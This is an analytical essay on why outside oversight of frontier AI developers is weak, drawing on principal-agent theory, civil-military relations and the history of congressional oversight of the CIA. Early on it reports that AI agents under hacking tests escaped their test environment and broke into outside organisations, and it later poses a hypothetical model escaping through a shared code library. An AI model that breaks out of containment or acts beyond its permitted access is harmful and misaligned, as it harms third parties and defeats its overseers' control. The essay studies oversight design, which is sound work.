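# Weak external oversight of AI developers: access to information, monitoring of compliance and influence over decisions

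## What outside oversight of an AI developer is, and who does it

Outside oversight of an AI developer is the examination of the company by people who do not work for it and who act on behalf of others, such as citizens, customers or a government. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Their overseers include government institutes, regulators, small nonprofit testing groups and, since September 2026, a consulting firm. Other industries have long had outside oversight. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, and laboratories test toys and electrical goods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Several of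 them work for organisations that would carry out such scrutiny, so they have some stake in the conclusion.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a controlled environment. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21 and said the models had been looking for solutions to the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Outside evaluators investigated later. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, and it found that its models had compromised three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*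 (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations the two companies' models entered that summer never noticed. In such cases the public depends on the developer to find the breach and disclose it.

### Oversight, audit, evaluation and regulation

Writers on AI use several overlapping terms for checks on a company. Internal governance means the company checks itself, for instance through a safety team that must approve a launch. Its weakness is that the company also wants to launch soon, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Public transparency means publishing information. The standard example is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. The developer writes the card, and NPR's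 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that details of how testers reached those results can be scant.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. An audit is broader: someone independent of the company checks its claims, systems and practices against a standard. For example, if a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, an auditor would compare that figure with the machines' logs. An evaluator could test the finished model without learning whether the figure was true. Audits of whole companies are still mostly a proposal. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established practice of assessing an AI developer's risk culture or internal processes from outside.

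Regulation consists of binding rules and an authority that enforces them, as in the European Union's AI Act. The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test and study advanced models. AISI has no rules to enforce, so it is not a regulator, although it is sometimes mistaken for one.

An overseer may run evaluations, commission audits, read system cards and rely on a statute, or may have only one of these to work with. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposed the narrower term "external scrutiny" for the work of outsiders who help produce risk assessments and other information about a developer's models. The paper argued that scrutiny is needed because a company may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco firms did for about fifty years, and because even a company that looks honestly may miss a fault, since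 a large model can behave in so many ways. Oversight, in the sense that applies to armies or banks, is broader because it also includes being able to act on the information that scrutiny produces.

### The three powers

An external overseer needs access to information, monitoring of compliance and influence over decisions. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar division in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). It wrote that voluntary cooperation with AISI does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public's and the company's assessments of safety differ.

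Access to information means that the overseer can obtain the facts it needs, including those the company would rather keep private. Brundage and colleagues note that, besides the model itself, an auditor might ask for material such as training records, logs, board minutes, internal incident reports and interviews with staff. Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before deployment, but MPs later voiced concern over press reports that AISI could not get access to some of them, according to Computer Weekly. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever decides on access can in practice veto the whole examination.

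Monitoring of compliance is the ability to tell over time whether the company keeps its rules and promises. Without it, an overseer knows only how the company behaved on the day of the visit. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, so accurate test results led to the wrong conclusion. With AI, this can happen even without deceit, because the product keeps changing. Evaluators have had a developer, without notice, update a model halfway through their tests or serve a weaker version when its machines were overloaded. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

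An overseer has influence over decisions if its findings can delay, change or stop what the company does, or lead to punishment. Without this power, officials can only appeal to the company's good sense. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, responded that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

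Outside evaluators have some influence even without legal powers. AISI and its American counterpart have found safety problems in tests before release, and the developers then fixed them. Those developers were willing to act on the findings, but it is less clear what happens when a company disagrees or when the fix would delay a launch. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a statement of purpose by the private evaluator Apollo Research, acknowledges that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

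Having one oversight power does little to make up for the lack of another. A regulator that is allowed to halt a release but cannot see inside the company has to guess when to use its authority. An evaluator who works inside the company may see a mistake being made but be unable to stop it without influence over decisions.

### What "civilian" oversight means

The phrase "civilian oversight" comes from the control of armies and police. In a democracy, generals command the troops, but an elected government decides whether to fight and a legislature approves the funding. In some cities, a board of residents reviews complaints against police officers. These civilians usually know less about the work than the people they oversee. Their authority comes from being outside the organisation and answering to the public, either directly or through those who appointed them.

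Applied to AI, the idea is that a developer's engineers may know best how a model works, but that does not give them the right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. The British committee took this view. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, it proposed that ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. At present, developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

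By this definition, a private evaluator is an outsider but not quite a civilian overseer, because voters can't remove its directors. Brundage and colleagues still prefer that private auditors do most of the examining, while governments set standards and punish violations. They argue that private firms can pay specialists more and grow faster, and that dividing authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. That last worry has some basis. In November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the American government's testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. But the White House, unlike a nonprofit in California, answers to voters. Public accountability and independence from politics are both desirable in an overseer, though they conflict.

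### Where in a model's life an outsider could look

To train a model, a developer feeds a very large body of data through a program on thousands of chips, often for months. Outside oversight could begin before this training run starts, when a safety problem may cost less to fix. Apollo Research proposes audits of training design, which would cover the data, the computing power and the plan of the experiment. Anderljung and colleagues suggest predicting a model's abilities from smaller models of similar design.

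During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An outsider could test a series of checkpoints to follow a dangerous ability as it emerges and compare it with the safeguards the company has ready. The results could inform a decision to continue, adjust or stop training.

Often the next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model in their work, before any public release and sometimes without one. This stage is easy to overlook because there is no product yet. A model can still do harm without reaching a customer, and a developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use, where tests of public products would not reveal them. The Hugging Face breach took place during a company's own testing. The British committee counts weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

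Some developers give selected evaluators access to a model shortly before release. The evaluators test what a malicious user could do with it and try to break the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. This timing makes sense because the model is nearly finished and the public does not yet have it, but it is also late, since the developer has already spent the money to develop it and usually has a release date in mind. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

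Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments come only after release, because they rely on public information and publicly available products. After release, developers keep updating the model and the software around it, and users find previously unnoticed abilities by phrasing requests differently or connecting the model to other tools. An outsider could therefore repeat earlier tests after each large change and collect reports of incidents. The company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines, but it cannot reliably recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published, because anyone may have a copy.

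### The overseeing bodies

The field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an NPR interview with Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the better resourced, and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

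Among the private groups, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests whether models could do dangerous things on their own. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo Research initially focused on models that deceive their developers. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs an association of evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on audit standards. Accenture, the consulting firm, entered the field in September 2026 with an agreement to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

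| Body | Legal status | What its access rests on |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government body without regulatory powers | Companies' consent |
| US CAISI, now CAISSI | Division of the Commerce Department | Companies' consent |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Law |
| US state authorities | Attorneys general and state agencies | Law, in states that have one; mainly published documents and incident reports |
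| METR | Nonprofit | Companies' consent |
| Apollo Research | Private; a nonprofit as of January 2026 | Companies' consent |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Companies' consent |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Companies' consent |
| AVERI | Private research institute | Companies' consent |
| Commercial auditors, such as Accenture | For-profit companies | Contract with the company they examine |

Public and private institutes alike therefore usually depend on the developer's consent for access. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not oblige them to, and NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law anywhere made such evaluations mandatory. The American response to the summer's incidents also relied on consent. In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, which Stanciuc (2026) described as voluntary in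 *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month six technology companies signed an accord at the White House, promising among other things to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord carries no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the results. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it also leaves open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

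Even a company's consent may not be enough for an outside body to test its models. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. AISI had to stop despite its staff and money, and Britain had no statute it could have used to insist on access. By October AISI was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

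## Why an overseer that knows less than the overseen loses control

Economists and political scientists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. When a car owner hires a mechanic, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The owner hires the mechanic because the mechanic knows more about engines, but this also makes it hard for the owner to tell whether a recommended repair is necessary. *The Bureaucracy*, a lecture on American government by Magazinnik, describes two problems that arise when the principal can't watch the agent perfectly.

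Hidden information means that the agent knows something important that the principal does not. Smokers know that they smoke when they apply for health insurance, and an insurer that cannot find out will attract more of them than it planned for, which economists call adverse selection. Hidden action, usually called moral hazard, means that the agent behaves differently after the deal because the principal cannot see what it does, as when an insured driver takes more risks.

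An AI developer can have both advantages. It may know before anyone else that its new model is good at breaking into computers, and it may cut short a safety test without telling anyone. The comparison with a mechanic is loose because the public never hired the developer, but the public bears part of the risk and relies on the developer to control that risk.

An overseer that lacks information can ask the party it oversees for help. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, recommends that developers be responsible for working out adequate safety practices while regulators draw on the developers' expertise. It also argues that developers need close oversight because their incentives can differ from society's. These recommendations are hard to combine, because a regulator that learns what counts as safe from a company will have trouble noticing when the answer merely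 suits the company.

Even inside government, officials become experts only if they get more freedom to decide in return, according to a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty that Magazinnik describes. In the model, only officials with strong views of their own find the effort worthwhile. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who conclude that handing decisions to experts amounts to giving up control of those decisions and others who think oversight is enough to keep the experts honest. Whether oversight works depends largely on what the overseer can find out and do.

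### Feaver's theory: working and shirking

Armies are a severe case of the problem. Feaver, a political scientist, described it in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) as the need for a military strong enough to do what civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only that. In 1998 he introduced a principal–agent model of the relationship between civilians and the military, and he later developed it into a book, *Armed servants* (2003).

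In the model, civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military. Close monitoring is more burdensome, so they do less of it when they expect officers to obey. Officers then choose whether to "work" or "shirk". An officer who puts great effort into a goal the civilians did not choose counts as shirking, as does one who exaggerates the cost of an operation to put them off it. Feaver argues that "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong", so this is shirking even if the officer's plan is better.

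Officers are more tempted to shirk when they want something different from what civilians want. They weigh that temptation against the chance that civilians will find out and the chance that civilians will then punish them. Feaver treated detection and punishment as separate questions. According to *Agency Theory*, an article on whether his ideas fit African armies, earlier principal–agent work had mostly taken punishment for granted. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, later asked when civilians punish officers who are clearly insubordinate.

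Feaver used the theory to explain why American officers mostly obeyed during the Cold War, although they often disagreed with civilian leaders. Owens (2003) summarises the explanation in *Civilian Rumsfeld*: civilians could monitor officers fairly easily, and officers expected punishment after President Truman dismissed General MacArthur, a popular hero. In the 1990s civilians still monitored closely, but officers expected less punishment and shirked more. The account is plausible but hard to test, since nobody recorded what officers expected, and researchers may be tempted to infer those expectations from the behaviour the theory is meant to explain.

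In the theory, a government also has many tools for controlling an army. It can write the rules of engagement, select the senior officers, order audits or take a task away. If it finds shirking, it can cut budgets, force officers into retirement or put them on trial. Most of these tools exist because the government pays the army and appoints its leaders. An outside overseer of an AI developer usually does neither, so it needs a law or a contract to give it comparable tools. Unlike a government punishing its army, however, the overseer does not risk a coup when it fines a developer.

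Better monitoring may also shift conflict to other issues. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that commanders who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain more over the resources that a president commits to a crisis. A closely monitored AI developer might similarly argue more about what the rules should be.

### When compliance pays

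The core of the theory fits into a short condition. An agent that cares only about gains and losses will comply when

p × F ≥ g

where p is the chance that the overseer detects a breach, F is the penalty that follows and g is what the agent gains from the breach. The product p × F is the expected penalty.

Suppose a developer has promised to run a six-week safety test before each launch, and skipping the test would earn it an extra $40 million because sales would start sooner. These figures and those in the table are invented.

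| Chance of detection | Penalty if detected | Expected penalty | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Runs the test |
| 25% | $100 million | $25 million | Skips it |
| 0% | $100 million | $0 | Skips it |
| 0% | $10 billion | $0 | Skips it |
| 50% | $60 million | $30 million | Skips it |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | Skips it |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | Skips it |

A larger penalty can make up for weak detection, but the penalty needed rises quickly as detection gets weaker. If the overseer catches one breach in ten, the penalty has to be at least $400 million, and if it catches one in a hundred, $4 billion. Deterrence fails if the overseer never catches a breach, however large the penalty, or if it catches every breach but nothing happens afterwards.

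Feaver's point about punishment also affects the expected penalty. If the overseer punishes only half of the breaches it detects, the expected penalty in the first row falls from $50 million to $25 million, and the developer skips the test. To set the right penalty, the overseer also needs to know what the breach is worth to the developer, but the developer holds the sales forecast needed to estimate that.

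More detection is not always better. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of AI companies and regulators in which the regulators slow down companies that they catch behaving unsafely. In one setting, a detection rate of about 0.6 best aligned the companies' behaviour with society's interests. Above that rate, regulators end up punishing companies that society would rather leave alone. The figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a target for a real regulator.

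The condition covers only breaches that a company chooses to commit. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company had not chosen the breach. A penalty can make a company more careful in general, but it can't deter a particular failure that nobody there foresees. For such failures, the overseer's own ability to notice a danger matters more than deterrence.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

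An overseer can detect breaches by looking for them or by waiting for someone to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of government agencies' work to find violations and discourage others. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example. To set up a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups means, such as access to documents and the right to sue, to examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy.

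McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer responding to complaints about agencies ("fire alarms") to looking for violations themselves ("police patrols"). Interest groups then do most of the monitoring, and members can spend their time on problems that voters care about and take credit for solving them. A Congress that seldom patrols may therefore still control the agencies.

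Patrols fail when the sample misses the violation or when the inspectors don't understand what they are looking at. They also fail because few people want to do them. A talk published by the Wilson Center compares the work to sifting through tons of worthless rock for one nugget, and notes that most members of Congress came to Washington to make new laws. Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out* observes that even oversight of foreign policy has mostly consisted of hearings after a scandal or crisis.

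An overseer that relies on others to report problems, an approach called fire-alarm oversight, often learns of them late. In 2014 news organisations and an inspector general reported long waits for care at American veterans' hospitals. Congress investigated and passed a law, but some veterans had already died while waiting. The Congressional Research Service treats the episode as a case of fire-alarm oversight.

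What an overseer learns from complaints also depends on who makes them. Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that students complain to a professor when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade, but not when the grade is unexpectedly high. A professor who relies on complaints will only learn about mistakes that lowered grades. Overseers also stop listening to people who complain too often, and may ignore those who can't supply evidence that others can check.

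With AI there may be nobody to complain. A model that a developer uses only internally has no customers, and some of the organisations that AI models broke into in the summer of 2026 never noticed. Alarms are more useful after a public release, when many people use the model and can report what goes wrong. Before release, an overseer depends much more on patrols.

Both methods also assume there is a rule to enforce, and the agent may have written that rule. Magazinnik cites the political scientist Rachel Potter, who objects that agencies do not simply wait for instructions from Congress. President Obama's health care law was more than 2,400 pages long but did not say whether insured women would have to pay for contraception, so the health department decided the question by writing a rule. AI developers similarly act before their overseers when they set their own safety thresholds.

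### The argument from the three powers

The case for requiring all three powers of oversight rests on five premises.

1. A developer sometimes gains from an action that the public would want to stop if it knew the facts.
2. An overseer without access to information can't tell which actions those are.
3. An overseer without monitoring of compliance has almost no chance of catching a breach between visits.
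4. An overseer without influence over decisions can neither stop a breach nor attach a penalty to it.
5. A developer that expects no penalty will take the action that pays.

If these premises are true, an overseer that lacks any one power will fail to stop the company from doing something the overseer exists to prevent when the interests of the company and the public diverge. The argument does not apply when their interests align. Even a weak overseer can help then, as government testers did when they found faults that developers were glad to fix.

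A hypothetical case shows how each failure would happen. A developer's staff use a model with strong hacking abilities, which the company has promised to keep off the internet. Connecting it would speed up research, a gain worth $40 million. The company's tests have shown that the model could also escape through a code library it shares with other systems.

Suppose first that the overseer lacks access to information. It has sensors on every network cable and can impose a fine of $100 million, but it sees only the documents that the company chooses to hand over. The company keeps the model offline because the sensors would almost certainly detect a connection. The overseer certifies that the company has kept its promise, but the model gets out through the code library. The overseer enforced its rule, but the rule addressed the wrong danger. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*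 (2025) uses a mathematical model to reach a related result. Even with strict penalties, a weak safety standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the firms that adapt an AI model and not to the company that built it. An overseer needs to know a good deal about the industry to decide which dangers and which companies a rule should cover.

Now suppose the overseer has full access and the power to close the project, but visits only once a year. The company connects the model the week after the inspectors leave and disconnects it before they return. It also deletes its network logs after thirty days, so the inspectors cannot use them to check most of the year. Complete logs that the company could not alter would reveal the breach, but they would be a form of monitoring, which this overseer lacks.

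Finally, imagine an evaluator who works in the building and can monitor the network live, but has no influence over decisions. She sees the connection the same afternoon. Her contract lets her write to the head of safety but not to anyone outside. The head of safety agrees with her but loses the argument with the person who runs the research schedule, so the developer faces no penalty even though detection was certain.

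Invented cases can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur. The frequency depends on whether something else can substitute for the power the overseer lacks.

### Objections

Samuel Huntington would have disputed the first premise. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957) he argued that the best way to control an army is to make its officers more professional. Politicians leave them free to run military affairs, and in return the officers stay out of politics and obey any legitimate government. Huntington called this "objective control". For AI, this would mean trusting engineers with a strong professional ethic to avoid unacceptable risks without much supervision.

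*Principled Agents* (2017) gives this view some support. It argues that the American armed services interpret unclear policies through their own cultures, so incentives alone do not explain what they do. Feaver also counts honour among the things officers want. In the enforcement condition, a professional ethic lowers g, the gain from a breach, because a breach is worth less to people who are troubled by committing it.

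But *Agency Theory* notes that Huntington's account risks circularity, because he explains obedience by professionalism and defines professionalism partly as obedience. Feaver adds that civilians interfered in military affairs throughout the Cold War, so Huntington's bargain can't explain why the United States prevailed. Even sincere norms may be vague in practice. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, found that senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. At an AI company, the engineers with the strongest professional ethic may not be the ones who choose the launch date. Professional norms make harmful conflicts of interest rarer, but they give an outsider no way to tell when people have stopped following them.

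Conscientious insiders pose a more serious challenge to the argument, because an overseer with no right to see documents may still learn about a hidden test result if an employee reports it. The employee already understands the material and knows where to look, while an inspector may not. The Congressional Research Service lists whistleblower protection laws among those that directly expanded Congress's oversight power.

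Still, an overseer can't decide when an insider will come forward. Employees may fear for their careers or share the company's view of the risk. The overseer also needs some way to check what they report. In the military, the debate has centred on whether officers should resign in protest. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) recounts an argument by the scholar Golby that real cases where an officer should resign are very hard to find, and that encouraging resignations would make civilians trust military advice less. A developer that feared its staff might likewise tell fewer of them about dangerous results. Even so, of the five objections, the one about insiders weakens the argument most. An overseer can do without some formal access if the law protects insiders and lets the overseer follow up on what they report, though following up is itself a limited kind of access.

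Legal liability might make constant monitoring unnecessary, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful whether or not an inspector is present. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator can increase spending on safety by raising the fines for accidents. But the model assumes perfect enforcement, with well-designed audits and sufficiently large fines, so it can't show that liability works without them. Liability also requires victims to know that they were harmed and to be able to trace the harm to the company, and a very large disaster could cost more than the company is able to pay. It is therefore a fair substitute for monitoring when the harm is visible, traceable and within the company's ability to pay, and is weakest for hidden breaches and catastrophes.

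An overseer without a veto could use publicity instead. John Stuart Mill thought a representative assembly should "throw the light of publicity" on what a government does. The evaluator in the example above would have had more power if she could have published her memo, because customers might have left and legislators might have called the company's executives to a hearing.

Publicity works partly because somebody else has the power to act on it. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that congressional hearings influence agencies because they carry an implied threat of legislation. *Agency Theory* suggests that governments too weak to punish their own armies could rely on regional bodies such as the African Union, but notes that the Union's action against Mauritania did not reverse the 2005 coup there. An overseer that can publish its findings has influence, so the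 fourth premise is too strong if it treats a veto as the only kind. But publication takes time to have an effect, and while it can punish a company for releasing a model's weights, it can't get them back.

Reputation counts against the last premise, since a developer with no legal penalty to fear may still worry about losing customers, investors and staff. For a company that depends on trust, this could do more harm than a fine. But people can only react to what they find out. Cameron and Gordon describe how, when voters can see politicians' actions but not the consequences, politicians "pander" by doing what looks good even when they know it will not work. A developer in the same position might announce an impressive series of tests before release and neglect the security of a model that only its staff use. An overseer that cannot impose penalties can therefore rely on reputational damage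 instead, provided that it can detect a breach and is free to make it public.

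## When civilians could not oversee armed forces and intelligence services

The officials and legislators who oversee the American armed forces and intelligence services have far more authority than anyone who examines an AI company. They set budgets, choose or dismiss the people in charge and write the law. Yet in four well-documented cases, they did not know what these organizations were doing, or knew and could not act on it. In a fifth case, a congressional committee on atomic energy had plenty of information and power, but critics accused it of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. These cases are known because records of them eventually came out, so they can illustrate how oversight fails but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

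### Nuclear war plans

In the 1950s Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that flew the nuclear bombers, also largely chose their targets. SAC answered to the president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. As commander of the armed forces, the president could ask to see any plan. In practice, officials in Washington issued broad guidance, and SAC's headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, turned it into a list of targets with bombs assigned to each.

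*The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg, 1983) traces how those plans grew. General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC from 1948 to 1957, went several years without submitting his annual war plan to the Joint Chiefs, although the rules required it. The planners also chose the technical assumptions. To be nearly certain of destroying each target, they assigned several weapons to many of them, and they counted damage from blast but not from fire or fallout. These choices sounded like matters for specialists, but each increased the number of bombs SAC appeared to need.

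In 1960 the government set up a joint staff to plan targets for both the Air Force and the Navy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its director was the commander of Strategic Air Command, so the reform extended his control to the Navy's weapons. That November President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to examine the first joint plan. Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, could follow the calculations. He reported that the plan called for much more destruction than its aims required. Eisenhower, a retired general, told an aide that the findings had frightened him, but the plan was still in place when he left office two months later. President Kennedy rejected it, and his defence secretary asked for options smaller than an all-out attack.

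Civilians in this case lacked access to information they still had a right to. They could have asked how Strategic Air Command (SAC) calculated damage, but they would first have needed to know that the answer mattered.

Before he developed his theory of working and shirking, Feaver wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of who controlled US nuclear weapons. A 1946 law gave custody of them to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. Officers objected that they could not answer a surprise attack if they first had to collect their bombs from civilians. The objection was reasonable and therefore hard to resist, so civilians gave up this physical check on the military, which held most of the stockpile by the early 1960s.

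### Congress and the CIA before 1975

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and left oversight to small subcommittees of its armed services and appropriations committees. Their chairmen were among the most powerful people in Congress, controlled the agency's money and could get answers from its officials. Senator Richard Russell, who led the Senate subcommittee for most of the period, told colleagues in 1956 that CIA officials had never failed to respond to a question.

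But the subcommittees asked few questions. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history published by the CIA, reports that the Senate armed services subcommittee on the agency met only once in 1951. At first the subcommittees had one or two staff members each. They usually kept no transcripts and had nowhere to store secret papers, so members gave their own notes to the CIA for safekeeping. The CIA's director discussed the most sensitive matters alone with a chairman, sometimes over breakfast. According to a review published by the CIA, a member of Congress first heard of the U-2, a plane built to spy on the Soviet Union, when the director visited Senator Leverett Saltonstall at home one afternoon in December 1955. The programme was already a year old.

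Saltonstall was content with this arrangement. In 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee of both chambers with its own professional staff, and asked how often the existing subcommittees met the CIA. Saltonstall said that one met it about twice a year and the other about once. He added that he himself was reluctant to go further, because he might learn information he "would rather not have" unless his duties required it. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 votes to 27.

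The CIA often wanted more meetings with Congress than Congress did. Its officials worried that legislators would create a stricter watchdog if the existing one looked idle, so they urged the chairmen who oversaw the agency to hold hearings. A House staff member asked why the agency needed hearings when it always got the money it requested. But the CIA was much less willing to let outsiders check its records. The General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress, tried to examine the agency and gave up in 1962 because it could not get meaningful access. An audit would have let it choose what to examine rather than rely on what the agency chose to discuss in briefings.

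More briefings might not have changed much while overseers agreed with the CIA. In early 1961 the agency told two House subcommittees about its plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to an agency memo, members of one subcommittee seemed satisfied. Senator William Fulbright is the only legislator Snider names who is known to have objected before the invasion, which failed within days.

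The congressional subcommittees that oversaw the CIA could get much of the information they asked for and had a great deal of influence over its budget. They did not monitor its compliance, partly because they did not want to. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered staff to report past activities that might cause a scandal. The resulting file ran to 693 pages and covered the opening of private mail, the infiltration of American political groups and drug experiments on people without their knowledge. His successor, William Colby, told four senior legislators that the file existed. Three accepted his assurance that the activities had stopped. The fourth, Representative Lucien Nedzi, read the file and took no further action in his subcommittee. He later said that the proper scope of congressional oversight remained uncertain 26 years after the agency's creation.

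In December 1974 the *New York Times* revealed much of this. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigation under Frank Church, and appointed none of the old subcommittees' leaders to it. Church's committee conducted more than 800 interviews over 15 months and, unlike its predecessors, read CIA documents and questioned CIA employees. It concluded that the agency had sometimes broken the law, and that its congressional overseers had known too little to prevent many of the abuses. It rejected Church's own description of the CIA as a "rogue elephant", because the agency had generally followed orders from the executive branch. Other civilians were therefore responsible for some of what Congress missed. In 1970, for example, President Nixon had directed the CIA to look into a coup in Chile.

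In 1974, Congress passed a law requiring presidents to approve covert operations personally and report them to six congressional committees. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

### The CIA's detention programme

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Senator Dianne Feinstein put the number of detainees at at least 119 in a statement carried by ENEWSPF (2014). By then, permanent intelligence committees in Congress oversaw the agency, with specialist staff, secure rooms and a legal right to be kept informed. But the law let a president limit information about a covert operation to a handful of congressional leaders.

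The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the CIA first briefed the committee's leaders on its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them. The CIA did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush publicly disclosed the programme. For four years, most members could not question a programme that the committee was legally responsible for overseeing. The few who knew could not discuss it with colleagues, so they had little way to build opposition.

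The committee also found that the CIA had given "extensive inaccurate information" to Congress and the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate report says CIA torture methods yielded no useful intelligence* (2014). MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) adds that the Justice Department and the CIA's own inspector general also received inaccurate information. Such information could pass from one overseer to another. For instance, the Justice Department relied partly on what the CIA told it about the methods when judging whether they were legal.

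The CIA disputed this account. In its written response, it admitted mistakes and some inaccurate statements but denied that it had systematically or intentionally misled anyone. Its director, John Brennan, rejected the committee's account of the briefings to Congress, according to Roll Call (2014). Roll Call also reports the committee's claim that an internal CIA review had found numerous inaccuracies in what the agency said about the programme's effectiveness. The National Interest's *The CIA's Greatest Fear*, an opinion piece sympathetic to the agency, argues that some legislators accepted the methods in private and later denied it. It says that Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, learned about waterboarding at a briefing. Pelosi said she had not been told interrogators were using it. Such disagreements are hard to settle when briefings are small and leave no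 record that both sides accept.

The investigation had weaknesses too. The committee voted 14 to 1 to begin it in March 2009, but Republicans soon withdrew. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, in *Minority Views*, note that the attorney general reopened a criminal inquiry into some interrogations that August. CIA officers then had good reason not to talk, and the committee relied on more than six million pages of documents without interviewing the officers. Documents written at the time are strong evidence of what the CIA told people, but weaker evidence of whether an official who got something wrong knew it.

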